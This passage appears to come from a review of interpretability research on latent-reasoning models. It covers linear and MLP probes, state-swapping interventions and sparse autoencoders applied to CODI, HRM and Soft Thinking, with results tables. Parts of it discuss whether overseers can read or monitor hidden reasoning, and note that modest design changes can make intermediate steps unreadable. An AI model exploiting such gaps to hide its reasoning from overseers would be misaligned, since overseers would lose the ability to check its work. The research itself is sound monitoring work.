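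The pattern of errors suggests that the model often doesn't need the earlier results, which is a simpler explanation than that it stores them in a format linear methods can't read. Suppose $x_t$ is 10. Then $s_{t-1} = 3$ and $s_{t-1} = 8$ both lead to 31, because 30 and 80 leave the same remainder after division by 50. Whenever $x_t$ shares a factor with 50, several earlier values merge into one, and the model no longer needs to know which it had. When the modulus is prime, values never merge, so the whole history matters. Liang and Pan compared CODI with models that wrote every step or answered immediately, on sequences of up to 32 numbers. The second column shows the share of possible inputs that merge values, which follows from the factors of each modulus.

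| Modulus | Inputs that merge values | Writes every step | CODI | Answers immediately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 (prime) | 0% | 100.0% | 8.7% | 5.4% |
| 43 (prime) | 0% | 28.7% | 8.6% | 5.3% |
| 47 (prime) | 0% | 90.9% | 8.3% | 2.1% |
| 49 | 13% | 100.0% | 20.0% | 8.5% |
| 46 | 51% | 93.6% | 16.7% | 5.9% |
| 50 | 59% | 100.0% | 44.0% | 25.8% |
| 48 | 66% | 100.0% | 91.1% | 45.6% |

CODI does well only when the task lets it discard information. Modulus 46 is hard despite its many merges because nearly all of them combine only two values. With a prime modulus, probes could not read even the last intermediate result, and CODI's accuracy was below 9%. The probes probably failed here because the model never computed the value, since a model that had stored the full chain in a nonlinear form should have been able to give the right answer.

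### A puzzle solver with two states

HRM is a useful comparison because it learns from puzzles and their solutions, without any text. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Rodrigues and Kang (2026) studied 27-million-parameter versions for hard Sudokus, 30-by-30 mazes, and the coloured-grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. They trained linear probes on the high-level and low-level states at several of the 16 repetitions.

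Probes are almost equally accurate on the high-level and low-level states. After the last repetition, probes for whether a digit repeats in its row were 88.3% accurate on the high-level state and 88.2% on the low-level one. Probes for whether the model's route through a maze is valid were 95.7% and 92.1% accurate, respectively.

Interventions gave a very different result. Rodrigues and Kang replaced one state with the same state from another puzzle and measured the change in performance, in percentage points:

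| State replaced | Sudoku cells correct | Valid maze routes |
|---|---|---|
| High-level, fifth repetition | −60.6 | −0.8 |
| High-level, last repetition | −66.7 | −26 |
| Low-level, fifth repetition | −2.3 | −43.2 |
| Low-level, last repetition | −0.1 | −43 to −56 |

In Sudoku, the high-level state carries the developing solution, and replacing it with the state from another puzzle pushes the output towards that puzzle's solution. In mazes, the low-level state carries the route until the end. Both states contain the same variables, as expected when each is an input to the other's update, but the probes can't show which copy the model relies on.

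Setting a state to zero had different effects from replacing it. In mazes, zeroing the low-level state at one repetition never lowered performance by more than 4.5 points. The model can apparently rebuild a missing route from the maze and the high-level state, but a wrong route causes errors. An experimenter who only zeroed states would have missed most of the low-level state's role.

Some of the high probe scores are also weak evidence, because one answer is much more common than the other. The Sudoku model fills in 81.8% of cells correctly, so always answering "correct" would score about 82%. Probes for whether a cell is correct scored 82.5% and 83.3%. About 92.4% of the model's maze routes are valid, so if the test mazes had a similar mix, the low-level probe's 92.1% is no better than always answering "valid". The clearest success is the digit in each Sudoku cell, which has ten possible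 values. Probes read it from the low-level state with 63.6% accuracy after the first repetition and 90.9% after the last.

Rodrigues and Kang then deleted the direction that each probe had learned, which did no more damage than deleting random directions. One reason may be that many directions work about equally well, so deleting one leaves plenty of others. In mazes, for example, five probes for dead ends, trained with different random seeds, averaged 83.5% accuracy on the high-level state, but their directions were almost perpendicular, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.02.

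### What the MLP probes say about format

On Sudoku, replacing the linear probes with MLPs raised accuracy by an average of 0.68 points for the high-level state and lowered it by 0.08 points for the low-level state. No variable gained more than 1.9 points. Rodrigues and Kang conclude that the variables are mostly linear. That is reasonable for the digits, whose linear scores are far above chance. But the linear score for whether a cell is correct is near the base rate, and the MLP didn't improve on it, which suggests only that neither probe found much.

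In mazes, MLP probes outscored linear probes by up to 17.4 points on the low-level state, mostly on whether the route connects the start and the goal. But a linear probe already reads connectivity from that state with 92.3% accuracy, so an MLP could gain at most 7.7 points. The comparison may have used different data or a different score. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the reported gain is weak evidence for a nonlinear format. Even a confirmed gain could mean that the MLP computes connectivity from information about the route.

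Sparse autoencoders didn't isolate the important variables either. Removing the 50 most active latents from the Sudoku model lowered cell accuracy by 3.6 points, and removing 50 random ones lowered it by 3.4. In a version of HRM trained with fuller gradients, the same removals lowered accuracy by 29.64 and 29.63 points. Rodrigues and Kang infer that the computation is spread across the whole state.

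The autoencoder itself may have caused the damage, because each test replaced the model's state with an imperfect reconstruction, which does harm regardless of which latents are missing. Only about 11% of the latents in the main autoencoder were active on more than 1% of inputs, so a random set of 50 would contain five or six of them. It would be odd for such a set to matter as much as the 50 most active latents. Comparing both results with a reconstruction that keeps every latent would show whether the damage comes from the reconstruction or from the missing latents.

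One of the more promising signals, how much the high-level state changes from one repetition to the next, needs no labels. This change shrank from about 3.0 to 0.09 in Sudokus that the model solved, while the state kept changing in those it failed. An overseer could use this to spot unreliable answers without knowing what any direction means, much as step lengths in Othello-GPT helped to reveal illegal moves.

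### Does training make these models readable?

Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that their success may be an artefact of training on written solutions. Training a model to replace the words "10 × 3 = 30" with a latent step encourages it to store something like "30" there. Liang and Pan tested part of this explanation by removing parts of CODI's training. When they removed the loss that aligns the student with the teacher, the last intermediate results were still readable. When they also stopped training the teacher to write its steps, the pattern disappeared.

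Rizvi-Martel and colleagues trained Coconut-style models from scratch, without showing them a complete written solution. In a two-layer model, the latent steps gave most weight to the correct next category and some to the alternatives, as expected from a parallel search. Accuracy on a simplified ProsQA was 94.5% with latent steps and 13.8% without.

But the training still supplied the intermediate answers one at a time, because the model had to output the first category on the path after one latent step, the second after two, and so on. It is therefore much less surprising that the logit lens can read the steps. This training may also exaggerate the fall to 13.8%, since a model that stops early has learned to output an earlier category.

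The result also depended on the model's size. With 12 layers, accuracy was 61.6% with latent steps and 63.0% without. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues take this as a sign that larger models find shortcuts. But guessing between the two categories in the question would give 50%, so the larger model may instead have learned the task badly.

HRM is never given text, but its training also favours readable states. After every repetition, a loss compares the model's current output with the correct solution. The output step computes that output directly from the high-level state, so the digits in that state have to be easy to extract. The low-level state has no output step of its own, which makes the digits found there better evidence that readable formats can arise without written reasoning.

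Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also examined a much larger model, QwQ-32B, using a method called Soft Thinking. It needs no extra training. Instead of picking one token, it feeds back an average of token embeddings, weighted by their probabilities $p_k$:

$$x_{t+1} = \sum_k p_k e_k$$

The mixtures were close to single tokens. Their average entropy was 0.18 nats, about that of two tokens with weights of 95.5% and 4.5%. Replacing a mixture with its most likely token barely changed the activations, with an average cosine similarity of 0.996. An overseer could probably follow most of this reasoning by writing down the top token at each step. This is reassuring about Soft Thinking, but we can infer little from it about large models that learn to use the freedom of latent steps.

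Liang and Pan ran the most direct test of training without intermediate answers. They trained a small ordinary transformer on their number sequences using only the final answers, with neither written nor latent steps. In a three-layer model, each intermediate result became readable at the next input, in the right order, but in a five-layer model the results were no longer readable. A model can therefore develop readable steps without being shown any, but a modest design change can make them unreadable. Liang and Pan read both models with the logit lens, so the five-layer model may have stopped computing the intermediate results or stored them in another format. Comparing quadratic or MLP probes on the five-layer model with the same probes on a model with random weights would help to tell which.
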